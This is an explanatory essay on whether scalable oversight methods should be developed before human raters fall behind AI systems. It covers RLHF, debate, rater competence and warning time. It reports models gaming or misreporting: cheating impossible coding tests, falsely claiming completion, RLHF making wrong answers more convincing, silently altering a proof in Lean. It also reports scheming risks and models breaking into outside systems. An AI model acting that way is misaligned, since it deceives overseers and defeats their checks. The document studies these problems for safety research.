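# The value of having scalable oversight methods ready before human raters fall behind

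## What is the insurance argument for scalable oversight research?

Scalable oversight is a field of AI safety research that aims to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably judge unaided. Google DeepMind calls it amplified oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes two definitions of the field. The first, from 2016, is about how to train a model well when people can check only a little of what it does. The second, from 2022, is about how to supervise a system that may outperform its supervisors at the task.

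The insurance argument defends scalable oversight research against the criticism that no laboratory uses it. Its proponents say the methods should be developed now and held in reserve. They are unnecessary while people can still judge what AI systems produce, but they will be needed urgently once people cannot, and there may be no time to invent them then.

### How raters' judgements train a model

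A language model first learns to predict text, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful or honest. Developers then shape its behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and raters, people who score or compare AI outputs, pick the best one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many of these comparisons to predict how raters would score answers they have not seen. The original model then produces many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters look at only a small share of the outputs, and the reward model scores the rest by predicting their judgement.

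This procedure uses only the ratings and does not check whether an answer is true. Raters' random errors do limited damage because they partly cancel out over many comparisons, but errors that most raters make in the same direction do not. Suppose raters who are short of time compare summaries of a long contract and tend to favour the more confident one. The reward model will learn to score confidence highly, and training will then produce more confident summaries whether or not they are more accurate.

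Chatbots can already become sycophantic, telling users what they probably want to hear, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, treat this as a case in which human ratings were the wrong thing to reward. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) warns more generally that once AI systems exceed people's ability to evaluate them, unreliable feedback may reward behaviour that only looks good. Training can also make the remaining faults harder to find because, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a model under pressure to win approval will lose the errors that reviewers notice and keep the ones they miss.

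Developers can train a model without raters when a mathematics problem has a known answer or a program has to pass a set of tests, because they can reward the correct result directly. Ratings matter most for tasks that have no such check. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks without clear evaluation criteria "fuzzy" and single out the hard-to-supervise ones, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding whether a picture shows a bus is fuzzy but easy to supervise, while deciding what a body of experiments implies about the safety of a new model is fuzzy and hard to supervise. Many developers also use feedback from AI systems, though *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes machine-made labels as potentially brittle.

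### What the methods are

Scalable oversight methods try to produce a better training signal on hard tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's safety strategy, sets a demanding target. The signal should be as good as one a human overseer could give if they understood every reason behind the system's output and could reflect on it without limit.

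In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, often a person, picks the winner. The judge assesses the arguments instead of doing the whole task. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. The verdict can serve as the reward in training.

Task decomposition breaks a question that is too hard to judge into easier parts. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by dividing it among AI assistants. A model then learns to reproduce the combined answer, and copies of that model become the assistants for harder questions. In recursive reward modelling, developers train helper models on human feedback and use them to help people evaluate the next, more capable model.

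In AI-assisted rating, a human still rates the output but has help from a tool, commonly a model that writes critiques of it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that such critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but the critiques can also describe flaws that don't exist. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites a finding that raters avoid relying too much on the model when they see its evidence but not its verdict.

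In weak-to-strong supervision, developers train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels without improving them, and rely on the model to generalise beyond the supervisor's errors. Bowkis and colleagues discuss reliance on generalisation as an alternative to scalable oversight, though other writers count both as parts of one field. The distinction matters little for the insurance argument, since either would address the problem of raters who can no longer judge a model's work.

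### The objection

Research on these methods takes money and, more importantly, the time of a small number of specialists. Critics object that this effort makes no AI system safer if no laboratory adopts the results. Their objection has some support, because Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a frontier laboratory (one that builds the most capable models) has used one of these methods in production.

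In a public exchange between safety researchers in February 2025, one sceptic argued, with low confidence, that safety researchers add nothing by developing such methods. If a method makes models more useful, capabilities researchers will find and adopt it anyway. If it doesn't, laboratories will ignore it, because the case that it reduces risk is too weak to justify the expense. The sceptic later conceded having been at least partly wrong. The argument is still a more serious objection than the complaint about adoption alone, because it would apply even to a method that works.

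The dilemma leaves out the case where a method is useful but so hard to get right that a laboratory will not develop it in the ordinary course of business. Rohin Shah, the Google DeepMind researcher who argued against the sceptic, thought debate was probably such a method, though he called this a weak bet. His reason was that debate would require many fiddly design decisions and expensive experiments before it brought any benefit.

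### The reply and its five premises

Shah did not dispute that his own methods were going unused. He wrote that there was "no point" in using MONA at that time, because RLHF and its variants, or training on directly checkable results, easily gave good enough alignment. MONA limits a model to plans whose value an overseer can foresee. It is related to scalable oversight more than a form of it, but the same reasoning applies. Farquhar and colleagues, with Shah as senior author, had taken the same position in print a month earlier. They did not recommend the method for then-current systems, but wanted researchers to explore such algorithms "ahead of time".

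Shah was speaking of the models of early 2025, and models have advanced a great deal since. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now say AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Shah's remark is therefore poor evidence that RLHF is still good enough in late 2026, though it remains a good guide to how a leading proponent understood the purpose of the research.

The case for developing scalable oversight before it is needed rests on how large the harm could be. For most risks from a new technology, Shah and colleagues favour a strategy of "observe and mitigate": deploy in stages, watch for trouble and then fix it, since the drawbacks of premature precautions can outweigh their benefits. They make an exception for harms large enough to significantly damage humanity, because waiting to learn from the first one would be too dangerous. They accept that research on future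 problems may therefore produce safeguards that turn out to be infeasible or unnecessary.

Laid out in full, the reply has five premises:

1. Raters can judge most outputs well enough today, so a costly oversight protocol would gain a laboratory little.
2. At some point raters will no longer be able to do so, on tasks that matter.
3. Lead time (how long it takes to bring a method from proposal to reliable use in training frontier models) exceeds warning time (how long passes between the first recognised sign that raters are failing and serious harm from their failure).
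4. Methods that researchers develop now will still work on the models of that later time.
5. Laboratories will adopt them when the need comes.

If raters are already failing on important work, scalable oversight methods are overdue, and a laboratory that delays using them is making a mistake. The case for the research would then be stronger than the insurance argument implies. Whether a method is worth using also depends on its alignment tax, the extra resources or lost performance it imposes on the developer. Shah's reason for leaving MONA unused was its alignment tax. A method with almost no tax would be worth adopting today for even a modest gain.

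If raters never fall behind on tasks that matter, however, there is no loss to insure against. The qualification "on tasks that matter" is needed because people can fail to understand an AI system's output without coming to harm. In its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players, who saw only after the game that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues observe that nobody needed to rate the move, because the rules of Go determine who wins. The dangerous cases lack such a clear measure of success. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of assessing whether a new AI system is safe to deploy, where the true test is deploying it.

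Raters could also fall behind because there is too much AI output to review, a problem that the reserve of oversight methods does not cover. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human reviewers long before difficulty does, and they know of no literature on extending human oversight to that much material. Debate and decomposition mainly address difficulty. They might help with volume if AI systems did most of the checking, but a protocol that requires more human attention per answer would worsen the shortage of attention.

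Whether anyone has to start early depends on how long a working method would take to build compared with how much warning there would be. If laboratories would have years of clear warning and could build a method in months, waiting would be better, since researchers could then design for the models they actually had. Shah and colleagues expect capabilities to rise without large jumps relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort, so problems should appear in weaker models first. But they also find it plausible that AI systems will speed up AI research, in which case those gradual steps could follow one another so fast that people have very little calendar time to react.

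Oversight methods built early are worth little if they no longer work when they are needed. Bowkis and colleagues give a specific reason to doubt that current methods will still work. Existing protocols assume that a person can correctly judge each small part of a problem and that the parts are easy to put back together, and neither assumption holds for a safety assessment that draws on many overlapping pieces of evidence. A defender can make the weaker claim that the research leaves behind trained people, test sets and a record of failed designs even if every present protocol becomes obsolete. That may be true, but it justifies a smaller investment. The need for methods to last is also in tension with the previous premise, since the further ahead of need researchers work, the less they know about the models their methods must supervise.

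If laboratories don't adopt the methods, the original objection still applies in full. A laboratory would have to recognise that its raters were causing the trouble, then accept the alignment tax even though its competitors might not. Shah doubted that laboratories would easily recognise the cause. In the February exchange he described developers who blame each failure on the difficulty of anticipating everything and never connect it to how they trained the model. Accepting the tax depends on what rivals do, and Shah and colleagues concede that restraint by some developers may accomplish little if an incautious one races ahead.

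### Insurance or option

The word "insurance" suggests that paying for the research is enough. That is nearly true of an ordinary policy. A homeowner pays a premium every year, and if the house burns down, the insurer is bound by contract to pay out. In a year without a fire, the homeowner gets nothing back but has no reason to regret the premium, because the policy's value lies in covering the bad case.

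An option is a right to act later without an obligation to do so. A company might pay a landowner for the right to buy a field at a fixed price within five years. To get a factory, the company must still decide to buy the field, find the rest of the money and put up the building. If it never decides, or if the field has flooded in the meantime, the right is worth nothing. An option can also pay off in good times, for instance when the business has grown and needs the space.

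The reply to the critics treats a reserve oversight method as partly like insurance and partly like an option. Like insurance, the method is most valuable if raters stop being reliable, and years of disuse do not show that the money was wasted. But no contract guarantees that it will help when needed. Somebody has to notice the failure, choose a method, adapt it to the current model and pay to run it. Shah and colleagues describe their aim in terms closer to an option, saying they want it to be "possible to quickly implement the mitigations if it becomes necessary".

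Describing the research as insurance tends to hide two assumptions, that the methods will still work and that laboratories will adopt them, because a policyholder seldom has to worry about either. A householder also both pays the premium and collects the payout, whereas in oversight research these roles are split. Governments, charities and universities can pay for the research, but only the laboratory that trains a model can decide to use the results, and much of the harm from a wrong decision would fall on people outside it.

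## Can human raters still judge what AI systems produce?

People can still judge most of what AI systems produce if they know the subject and have enough time, but both conditions already fail in places. A rater may lack the competence to tell a right answer from a wrong one, however long they spend on it, while a competent rater may have more output than they have time to check. Training may also have steered the model towards errors that raters tend to miss, so that even a competent rater with enough time approves bad work. The distinction matters for the insurance argument because money can pay for more reviewers and more hours, but neither helps when nobody understands the work well enough to judge it.

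### Competence: OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by a model it had not released. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Research mathematics is a useful test of raters' competence. The claims are new, so nobody can look up the answer, but a proof is either valid or invalid and experts normally agree which.

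Experts caught some errors quickly. Within a day of releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

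Other manuscripts were too hard for their readers to follow. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, says in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, thought seven of them relevant, and warned that mathematicians would need time to accept the results.

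A paper can be hard to follow because the mathematics is beyond the reader or because the author explains it badly. OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases. If clearer writing makes the same proofs readable, the mathematics was not beyond the experts. The October release is therefore better evidence that experts can't judge such work quickly than that they can't judge it at all.

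A 1,147-page proof that OpenAI announced on 26 October may be a harder test. It concerns the Yang–Mills problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI is withholding the text while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and that the committee first wants to be convinced the proof is correct. Until others can read it, nobody knows whether specialists can judge it.

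### What formal proofs settled

For part of the October release, OpenAI supplied proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. An AI system wrote both the theorems and their proofs in Lean. If Lean accepts the code and the code contains no gaps or extra assumptions, the theorem as written in Lean is true, and no person has to follow the argument. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results came with such a formal proof. Sutherland's worry was about the results that did not have one.

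A person must still check that the theorem proved in Lean is the one announced, because Lean will also accept a correct proof of a weaker or different statement. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman makes this point in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and adds that checking a proof in Lean doesn't explain why the result matters. His example is OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The proof covers fluids under a specially designed external force, a case he considers far more questionable than the unforced one.

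A formal proof can also be right when the written proof beside it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this with school algebra in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They wrote a faulty proof of the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative between −1 and 1, instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to put the faulty proof into Lean, the model silently used the correct factorisation, so Lean confirmed the theorem without checking the argument they had supplied.

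Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. At one point the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest statement in the Lean code is weaker because it needs m + 5. They conclude that the Lean code gives no assurance that the written proof is right, but they do not claim that the proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a genuine solution, Hindustan Times reports, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

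Lean's proof check is a sound reward for training models to write formal proofs, but this mismatch would make it an unreliable reward for written explanations. An explanation would still receive full reward if the translator silently repaired its mistakes. A developer who wants models to explain their mathematics truthfully therefore still needs somebody to read the explanations.

### Time: code review at one company

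The software industry has better data on what happens when competent people run out of time. Programmers submit each code change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before merging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set engineers a goal of doubling their merged pull requests with AI's help. By the end of the study period, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI and was handling 3.1 times as many as in early 2025. The pool of reviewers was only 1.5 times as large, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

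Human reviewers kept pace by looking less closely. The share of pull requests they reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share they left written comments on fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Automated reviewers filled the gap, increasing their coverage from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

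The company's records show no sudden drop in quality to match. He and colleagues call the merge rate "essentially flat", though they report in a footnote that it was 91% before and 85% after. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

These figures are evidence against the idea that lighter review soon does visible damage, but only weak evidence that the reviewers' judgement held up. Reviewers help decide what gets merged, so if they approve more code without close scrutiny, the merge rate stays high whatever the code's quality. The revert rate is more informative, because somebody has to notice a fault before undoing a change, but it misses faults that nobody has noticed yet. He and colleagues warn that both measures miss defects, incidents and code that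 is hard to maintain. The study also doesn't show why reverts stayed low. The automated reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or many of the earlier human comments may have done little for quality.

The company did not limit its spending on AI tools, so its reviewers probably faced more AI output than most. Code reviewers also differ from RLHF raters because their approvals do not directly train a model. But raters, too, have limited time to check a growing volume of output, and mathematicians faced the same problem in October. Infobae reports that OpenAI had to publish a guide of about 40 pages to the manuscripts, and that Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts overwhelming.

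Reviewers in a hurry also have fewer shortcuts than they used to. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that academic referees long treated clear prose as a sign of clear thinking, and a thorough description as a sign of a thorough method. Those signs were useful when good writing took effort. Now that AI systems can write competent prose on demand, referees have to examine the substance of every submission, which takes longer. Kostakos bases this argument on how the technology works and does not measure how much worse referees have become.

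### Errors that training selects for

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems, before and after RLHF. Training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. The models are long obsolete and the evaluators were short of time, so the numbers are weak evidence of how well a specialist could check a current model. The experiment did show that ordinary RLHF can make wrong answers harder to catch without anybody intending it.

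Figures from 2026 show that newer models still give misleading answers under pressure. Bowkis and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a document of test results that Anthropic published with the model in April 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, the model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. Bowkis and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. These figures can't be used to rank the two models, because trying to cheat a test is different from lying about the result.

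These rates are limited evidence because they come from impossible tasks, an extreme case in which the honest response is to report failure, something a model trained to succeed has little practice at. The rates also measure how often the models misbehaved, not how often they fooled anybody. The testers knew the tasks were impossible, so they could recognise every claim of success as false. An ordinary user who did not know this might see only a program that passed its tests.

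The cause is uncertain too. Cheating on a test is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high training score in a way the developer did not intend. A model can learn to do this from automatic tests, with no human rater involved. A false report of success is closer to what Wen and colleagues studied, because it works only if the reader believes it.

Mathematicians describe AI errors of the kind that would survive if training removed the ones readers noticed. In February 2026 several AI systems attempted First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems whose solutions are hard to check without expert review, as OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges. The mathematician Daniel Litt estimates in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the systems together solved perhaps eight, but they also wrote thousands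 of pages of garbage. Some buried a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation, where a reader could easily miss it. Human authors also make mistakes in long calculations, so the pattern alone does not show that training was responsible.

### The evidence that people can still judge

Human raters still seem able to judge difficult research when they know the question unusually well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues ran "shadow evaluations". They gave leading AI agents the central question from each of two strong but unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and asked the papers' own authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both pieces of work.

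The sample was only two papers, and the graders were almost the best-placed people in the world to judge the work because they had already spent a long time on the same question. A typical rater lacks this advantage. It is also easier to reject work that fails to answer a question than to find a subtle flaw in work that appears to answer it. Even so, the study is evidence against the claim that human judges in general can no longer assess AI research output.

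In January 2026, Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, drew a similar conclusion from his own work. He wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers were still doing alignment on "easy mode", because models were not yet really superhuman and people could read and understand their outputs. His team relied on being able to do so to create training data, read records of model behaviour and measure progress. Once people no longer understand what models are doing on many tasks, he expects alignment work to resemble improving a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust.

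His colleague Evan Hubinger had reached the same view in late 2025, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He argued that if a person can read a transcript and tell whether the model misbehaved, developers have a reliable judgment to work from and can keep fixing the problem until it goes away. He thought models were still well within the range that people could judge this way. Some transcripts had become so long that reviewers needed a model's help, but he attributed this to how much the model was doing, not to any of it being too hard for people to understand.

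Leike and Hubinger were both writing about whether people could understand the outputs if they tried. In the same post, Leike reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, was already doing most of the transcript reading. The team could have read the transcripts itself but mostly did not, so it relies on Claude to notice what matters. Both statements were also made most of a year before the mathematics manuscripts, and models improved quickly in that time.

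In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote that developers had "arguably gone past" the point where reliable human supervision could scale far enough to keep models safe, but that models had continued to become better aligned. He attributed this partly to there being little scheming (covert pursuit of a hidden goal) or collusion, which lets developers use models to monitor other models.

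Barak and Hubinger may disagree less than it appears, since Barak is discussing supervision of everything models do and Hubinger the review of a single transcript. But if Barak is right, human supervision has already fallen short without the harm that the insurance argument predicts, because fairly simple AI monitoring took over. A defender of the argument can reply that AI monitoring is itself an early form of scalable oversight, and that by Barak's own account it depends on models not scheming.

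### Why raters fall behind task by task

Human rating will not become unreliable for all tasks at once, because some depend on the rater's judgement much less than others. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. On hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is systematically flawed, people tend to err in the same direction, so even a unanimous panel can be wrong.

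Deciding whether a test of honesty measures honesty is a task of this kind, and so is choosing which line of research deserves funding. Bowkis and colleagues also give an example from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. Consulting more physicists would not have corrected the error. They gave up the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. This kind of correction works less well in fields where experiments are harder to interpret, such as psychology.

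On crisp tasks, a mechanical check can replace the rater, because checking an answer does not require understanding how the model found it. A formal proof covers every case of the theorem it states, but software tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include, and a model can sometimes pass them without solving the problem.

| Task | What can replace the rater | What a person still has to judge |
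|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | A proof checker such as Lean | Whether the formal statement matches the claim |
| Writing a program to a specification | Automatic tests | Whether the tests cover what users need, and whether the model cheated |
| Summarising a long contract | No complete check | Whether the summary is accurate and leaves out nothing important |
| Deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model's safety | No complete check | The whole conclusion |

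A single project can contain both kinds of task. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did well at engineering, where code either runs or fails, and poorly at answering the research question. Developers can go on improving models at checkable work long after raters have stopped being able to follow it, and the judgements that surround that work may then become harder. Somebody who cannot follow an experiment will struggle to say what its result means. (Automated alignment research, in which AI systems study how to make other AI systems safe, is full of such judgements.)

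Leike reports that his team spent much of 2025 focusing its scalable oversight research on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. His best guess was that reasoning did not help with the fuzzy tasks for which the team had correct answers, so its techniques had little to improve. Scalable oversight methods may therefore be least developed for the tasks on which raters are most likely to fail.

### How would anyone notice?

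A laboratory normally learns how good its model is by asking people, which stops working if those people misjudge the model's outputs. Approval ratings rise when a model improves, but also when it gets better at seeming right. Agreement between raters is no more reliable. Random mistakes show up as disagreement, but raters who share a blind spot make the same mistakes and so agree. To detect this failure, a laboratory needs a source of truth that its raters lack.

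Developers can check whether raters are still reliable by testing them on questions with known answers. The impossible coding tasks worked this way. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that are easy for a specialist and hard for everyone else, or research problems that scientists solved after the model's training data ended. They also propose an exercise in which one team instructs an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them. In all such tests, the planted or known errors may not resemble the ones a model makes unprompted, so raters could pass and still fail on real work.

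In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. When AI reviewers raised a point that no human reviewer had raised, it was correct 81.8% of the time, so human reviewers were missing many valid criticisms. This doesn't necessarily mean that they are falling behind, because two human reviewers of the same paper also rarely make the same criticism (their overlap was 3.4%). AI reviewers agreed with each other much more often, which suggests that they may share blind spots. The study also still needed scientists to judge which of the AI reviewers' points were correct.

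Later outcomes can also show whether a rater judged correctly. A reverted code change or a withdrawn manuscript shows that somebody approved work they should have rejected. This works for errors that come to light soon and do little harm in the meantime. It does not help with errors that stay hidden or that people discover only when they cause a disaster.

Most of these checks depend on someone who can judge better than an ordinary rater, usually a specialist with more time. A laboratory can measure the gap between the two only while the specialists are still reliable. If it waits until they fall behind too, it will have no trustworthy baseline.

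## How much warning would there be, and how long do methods take to develop?

The insurance argument works only if a new oversight method takes longer to develop than the warning lasts. Past methods give some idea of how long development takes. Nobody can yet measure how long the warning will last, because the warning period ends with a serious harm that has not happened. Estimates depend on how fast models are improving and on whether developers recognise the failures they see.

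### How long past methods took

The table counts from the paper that introduced each method to the first major product known to use it.

| Method | Introduced | First tried on language models | First major product | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | June 2017 | 2019 | InstructGPT, January 2022; ChatGPT, November 2022 | 4 years 7 months; 5 years 5 months |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | December 2022 | Claude, March 2023 | 3 months |
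| Debate | May 2018 | About 2023 | None known by December 2026 | More than 8 years so far |

RLHF began in 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that came closer to the behaviour they wanted. No language model of the time could follow instructions, so nobody could have used the method to build an assistant. When OpenAI tried it on the language model GPT-2 in 2019, the model learned to summarise texts mostly by copying sentences out of them, partly because raters found copied sentences easy to approve. OpenAI got much better summaries in 2020 with larger models and closer contact with its raters. It tested InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, with customers for more than a year before making it the default for programmers who used its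 models in January 2022.

Much of that time was therefore spent waiting for a good enough model. GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, and InstructGPT became the default twenty months later. A developer who already had a capable model might need closer to two years than five.

Constitutional AI was much quicker to develop. Developers write a list of principles, and the model criticises and revises its own answers using them. An AI system then compares answers in place of human raters. The three months in the table exclude any work Anthropic did before publishing, and Anthropic could reuse most of the machinery of RLHF. The approach has since become ordinary practice. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that AI systems now usually do the evaluating when developers reward a model for following a "spec" or "constitution".

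Debate has taken the longest to develop. In the first experiment, in 2018, two programs took turns revealing single pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that could not see the rest. Tests with language models followed about five years later. In February 2025 Rohin Shah said debate did not work yet, though he thought it more likely than not that his team would get decent results in some language-model setting, possibly a toy one, by the end of that year. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reported gains in 2026, but Bodkin and colleagues knew of no laboratory using such a method in production.

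Shah gave two explanations for the delay, with different consequences for the insurance argument. The first was that models were not capable enough, which he thought might be the only real bottleneck. If so, work done before the models are ready saves little time. The second was the fiddly design work, which early practice could shorten a good deal. He made a similar point about MONA, saying that a laboratory would do it badly if it first tried it when problems arose, but much better if it had already practised.

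Pachocki gives some support to the view that capability comes first. He describes progress in alignment and monitoring as "very intertwined with general AI progress", citing RLHF and chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Nobody could have perfected that kind of monitoring before models reasoned in writing.

Three methods are a small sample, and the two that reached production, RLHF and Constitutional AI, are favourable cases because they made products visibly better. That gave laboratories a commercial reason to finish them. Laboratories would probably take longer to adopt a method that mainly prevents errors nobody can see, even if the technical work were no harder.

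### How fast models are improving

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon used by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025. METR later lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By spring 2026 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements beyond that point unreliable with its current tasks.

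AI systems are also doing more of the research that produces their successors. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it needs outside confirmation.

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding, that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the rate of improvement rose 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

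Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Ben Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 once it includes other laboratories' models. Infobae adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up.

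There is still a case that AI is not yet accelerating its own progress. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, rejects that view but concedes that someone looking only at public models could have defended it, because they showed no clear change of pace apart from one jump at Claude Mythos. The evidence against the view comes largely from unreleased models. Human researchers also remain heavily involved. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in September that more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and that researchers delegated very little high-level planning. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but Infobae reports that it had little confidence in that conclusion.

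These figures come mostly from tasks with clear answers, where developers often don't need raters, and none of them measures how fast raters are falling behind. Pachocki writes that current training generally improves abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify. Models may therefore be overtaking raters on tasks without clear answers more slowly than the benchmarks suggest.

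Faster progress would still shorten the warning. Suppose that at the old pace three years would have separated the first recognised sign of failing raters from serious harm. At twice the pace, the same advance in capability takes eighteen months. METR's wider range for the speed-up, from 1.3 to 3 times, would make it anything from twelve to twenty-eight months. The three years are only an illustration, but the example shows how much the comparison depends on an uncertain number. RLHF's twenty months from capable model to standard product fall inside that range. (AI assistance might shorten lead time as well.)

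### Would developers recognise the warning?

Safety researchers disagree about whether bad rewards could take developers by surprise. In an online discussion of debate as an oversight method, one argued that this was unlikely, because before any model could cause a catastrophe by exploiting a flawed reward, earlier models should do the same with bad but not catastrophic results, and developers would notice. This researcher thought the main benefit of scalable oversight was a better product, since a model that exploits its rewards is less useful.

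Shah agreed that this kind of failure would not come as a surprise. He was more worried that bad rewards might make a model more likely to scheme. He was very unsure about this effect but thought it could be large. He expected that even scheming would probably give some advance sign.

In his exchange with the sceptic, however, Shah described how developers could see many failures and still miss the warning. In his example, a coding model learns during training to leave out error-checking code because programs run faster without it. The programs later break in use, and developers repair each one without noticing that training rewarded the omission.

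The sceptic found this plausible and suggested that laboratories disclose more about how they train models, so that outsiders might spot the common cause. Shah doubted this would work, because the disclosure would have to be drastic and would conflict with security and commercial secrecy.

These positions are compatible, because weaker models may fail first and visibly while developers misread the failures. Warning time starts only when someone recognises what the failures mean, so years of visible failures could provide very little warning time.

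The security incidents of 2026 are a partial test of whether serious but survivable failures come before a catastrophe. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' systems. None caused a catastrophe, so in this respect the survivable failures did come first. Some took a while to come to light. Anthropic found three by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, and after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed in September that its model had broken into three companies in May.

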